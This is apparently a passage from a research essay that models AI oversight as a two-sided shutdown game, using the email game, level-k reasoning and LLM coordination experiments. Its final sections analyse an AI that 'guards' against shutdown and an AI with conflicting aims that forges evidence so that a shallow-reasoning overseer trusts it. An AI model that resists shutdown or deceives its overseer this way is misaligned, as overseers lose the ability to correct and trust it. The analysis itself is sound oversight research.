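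Lederman's numerical example also applies to the shutdown game, with a gain of 1, a loss of 2, a 50% chance of conflict, and 10% of messages lost.

- A rash AI defers as soon as it has sent its evidence, although it should expect to lose about 0.58 by doing so.
- An overseer who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be rash trusts it once the evidence arrives. She gives its deferring a probability of about 79%, and she needs only 67%.
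- A careful AI that thinks it is 60% likely to be facing that overseer defers after one confirmation, by the same arithmetic.
- An overseer who is certain that the AI is careful trusts it once she receives a reply to her confirmation.

If the careful AI meets the overseer who is certain that it is careful, both are rational and each is certain that the other is rational. They can cooperate because the AI thinks the overseer may suspect it of being rash.

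Lederman accepts that the breakdown would return if we stipulated common belief in rationality, but denies that this is paradoxical, because our intuitions concern people, who have no such common belief. That defence may be weaker for AIs, because two copies of one model, or an AI and an automated overseer that can inspect each other's code, might come closer to common belief in rationality than two people ever do.

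Doubts about rationality also make cooperation possible, but they don't make it likely. If the suspicion were that the AI guards for no good reason, the same chain of beliefs would spread refusal instead. A guarantee that depends on the two sides misjudging each other also weakens as they get to know each other, which fits the later rounds of Camerer's experiment.

### Limited depth of reasoning

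Economists often use levels to describe limited reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the other side. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player may choose a best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose a level-0 AI always defers and a level-0 overseer always trusts. In the email game, a level-1 overseer trusts once the evidence arrives, and a level-1 AI defers whenever the aims are compatible. If each player thinks the other is exactly one level below them, a level-2 AI needs one confirmation before it defers, a level-4 AI needs two, and a level-100 AI needs fifty. In any population, refusal therefore becomes rarer as messages accumulate, though no single number of messages is enough for every level.

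Strzalecki proved that a single number of messages can be enough for every player to act if deep reasoners keep assigning enough probability to much shallower ones. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, this holds even if some players reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their share. But the result depends on level-0 players, because if they always refuse to act, everyone else refuses too.

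Strzalecki points out that, in this model, raising a player's level of reasoning ability without changing its beliefs about others leaves its behaviour the same. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) notes that "level-k" can mean either a limit on how far a player reasons or a restriction on what it believes about others. An overseer may be at level 1 because she can't follow a longer argument, or because she thinks the AI doesn't reason about her. Telling her that it does would make a difference only in the second case.

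Even a very slight doubt about depth of reasoning can change the predictions. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) study players who reason without limit, believe that the other does too, believe that the other believes this, and so on up to some finite level, which can be set as high as one likes.

The argument starts with a player who has beliefs about the payoffs but none about the other side's beliefs. Take the global game in which cooperating is worth θ, minus 1 if the other side refuses, and suppose this player thinks θ is equally likely to be 2 or −1. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 on average if the other side cooperates and −0.5 if it refuses. The player thinks the other side could do anything, so both choices are rationalizable. They are also rationalizable for anyone who has the same beliefs about θ and expects to face such a player, and the same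 argument applies at each further level of beliefs. Each choice is strictly best against some behaviour by the other side, so small errors in beliefs do not rule it out.

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem assumes common belief that everyone reasons without limit, so it does not apply here. Heifetz and Kets dropped that assumption and proved that in some models every strict equilibrium survives small errors, including errors about how far the players reason. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends their result on global games to cases where limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor".

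In the global game, doubt about depth of reasoning can remove the single cutoff at θ = 0.5, because both choices can be rationalizable at almost any estimate between 0 and 1. The two sides may cooperate at θ = 0.4 or refuse at θ = 0.6. The guarantee therefore holds over a wider range, but only in the weak sense.

### How far people reason

Experiments suggest that many people stop after a step or two of reasoning about what others think. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes one way to measure this, a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. A player who ignores the other would naturally ask for 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so the request indicates how many steps the player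 took.

Limited reasoning also explains much of what people do in coordination experiments. Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, analysed coordinated attack games with either public or private information about the payoffs. Models of limited depth predict the main findings, including that people follow threshold strategies and behave differently depending on whether the information is public. Equilibrium theory mispredicts the effects of public and private information. This weakens the case for using the global-games cutoff to predict what a human overseer will do, though it doesn't show that an AI would depart from the cutoff in the same way.

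Lederman cites several experiments, including one by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) and one by Thomas and colleagues (2014), as evidence that many people try to coordinate without common knowledge. Strzalecki notes, however, that people in Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels's experiment behaved differently from those in Camerer's.

An overseer's actions also depend on how she thinks the AI reasons. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played "beauty contests" against language models. Each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. With two players the lower number always wins, so choosing zero is never worse than choosing another number, yet many people choose a higher one. The study found that people expect language models to be both rational and cooperative. In the two-sided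 shutdown game those expectations can conflict, because a rational AI guards if it doubts that the overseer will trust it.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in the electronic mail game or the two-sided shutdown game. The closest substitute is the stag hunt, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes among its games. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Compared with hunting hare, hunting stag gains 1 if the other player also hunts stag and loses 2 otherwise, so it is the better choice only when the other player is more than 2/3 likely to hunt stag. The two-sided shutdown game has the same incentives and the same threshold. A riskier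 version of the stag hunt raises the loss to 3 and the threshold to 3/4.

Across all the games, the study found that models behave alike in competition, but how much they cooperate varies by provider and model generation. An overseer who has learned what one model expects of her can't assume that its successor will expect the same.

Copies of one model often coordinate well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies play one-shot games without communication, after telling them that the other player was the same model. In most types of two-player game, the proprietary models and several open-weight ones scored above the Nash equilibrium benchmark, especially when the players had to match actions. Open-weight models scored below it when the players had to choose different actions or preferred different outcomes. Larger models were not reliably better. In team games with three actions, most models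 scored below the benchmark.

This evidence applies more to several AIs than to an AI and its overseer, since a human is not a copy of the model. It also doesn't show whether the AIs would be safe, because copies that can match each other's actions without communicating could all defer or all guard.

Coordinating with a different kind of player requires understanding how that player thinks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests this with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, against opponents that reason at levels 0 to 9. The correct choice is always exactly one level above the opponent's, so a model can fail by reasoning too far or not far enough. In one condition the model reads a description of how the opponent reasons, and in the other it sees only the opponent's past choices. An AI at work would usually face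 the second condition, because it would have to infer its overseer's depth of reasoning from her past choices. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that larger models reason more deeply. If that is right, the gap in reasoning depth between AIs and their overseers will widen as models get larger.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), language models play a tailor and a surgeon who must pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The paper varies what the players know about each other. When each knows the other's profession and both know this, "stitches" is the obvious choice because it suits both. In another condition, the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows only that the other player knows the surgeon's profession. "Scalpel" then seems the better choice, since the surgeon can base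 a choice only on their own profession and the tailor can work this out. The better-informed player has to adapt to the other, as an AI would have to adapt to an overseer who knows little about it.

Shared associations can also settle which convention to use. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham who had answered questions under three instructions: pick any answer, guess what a partner would pick, or try to give the same answer as the partner. The comparison matters for oversight because an overseer and an AI can rely on an obvious answer only if the same answer is obvious to both.

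*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language models that play coordination games while a mechanism corrupts their messages. In the email game, by contrast, every message that arrives is true, and doubt arises only when no message arrives.

### An AI that reasons further than its overseer

In the original off-switch game, a level-1 overseer chooses as well as one who reasons without limit, because she only has to compare *U* with 0. In the two-sided game, the outcome depends on the AI's belief about how deeply she reasons.

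Take the email version again, with a gain of 2, a loss of 3 and 1% of messages lost. The overseer is at level 1. She assumes that an AI with compatible aims simply defers, so she trusts it as soon as the evidence arrives. The AI can follow any argument, however long, and chooses its best reply to what it believes about her. The table gives the results for compatible aims:

| What the AI believes about her | Confirmations it needs before deferring | Both cooperate | She trusts while it guards | AI's average payoff | Her average payoff |
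|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Level 1 (correct) | 1 | 98% | 1% | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 96% | 3% | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| Level 99 | 50 | 37% | 62% | 0.73 | −1.14 |
| No limit | Never defers | 0% | 99% | 0 | −2.97 |

An AI that reasons more deeply than its overseer does little harm if it judges her reasoning correctly. It knows that she already trusts it, so it waits for one confirmation and then defers. If it instead assumes that she reasons as it does, it expects her to carry out the full induction and guards every time. She goes on trusting it and takes the loss, while the AI only forgoes the gain from cooperating.

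Once the AI has a confirmation, it should defer if it is at least 60% sure that the overseer trusts on the evidence alone, so it doesn't need to be certain of her level. If she tells the AI her rule and keeps to it, her level no longer matters, because the AI needs only a belief about what she will do.

The overseer's choice depends on how she thinks an unreflective AI would act. If she thinks it would choose at random between deferring and guarding, she gives deferral a probability of 50%. She needs 60% to trust it, so she restricts it even when she has the evidence. An AI that knows she will do this guards. If she thinks an unreflective AI would simply defer, she trusts it. Current models usually stop when told to, which gives her some reason for the second view, although a model that obeys a shutdown request might not leave the switch alone when nobody is asking it to stop.

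So far, AIs could not forge the evidence. Suppose instead that an AI with conflicting aims can send the same evidence as a compatible one, and benefits if the overseer trusts it while it guards. A level-1 overseer takes the evidence at face value. If 5% of AIs have conflicting aims and the compatible ones defer, trusting an AI that sends the evidence is still worth 1.75 to her on average, so an overseer who foresaw the forgery would also trust it. If more than 40% have conflicting aims, her average payoff from trusting is negative, and only an overseer who thinks about why the AI sent the evidence will refuse. If half had conflicting aims, for example, a level-1 overseer would lose 0.5 on average each time she received the evidence.
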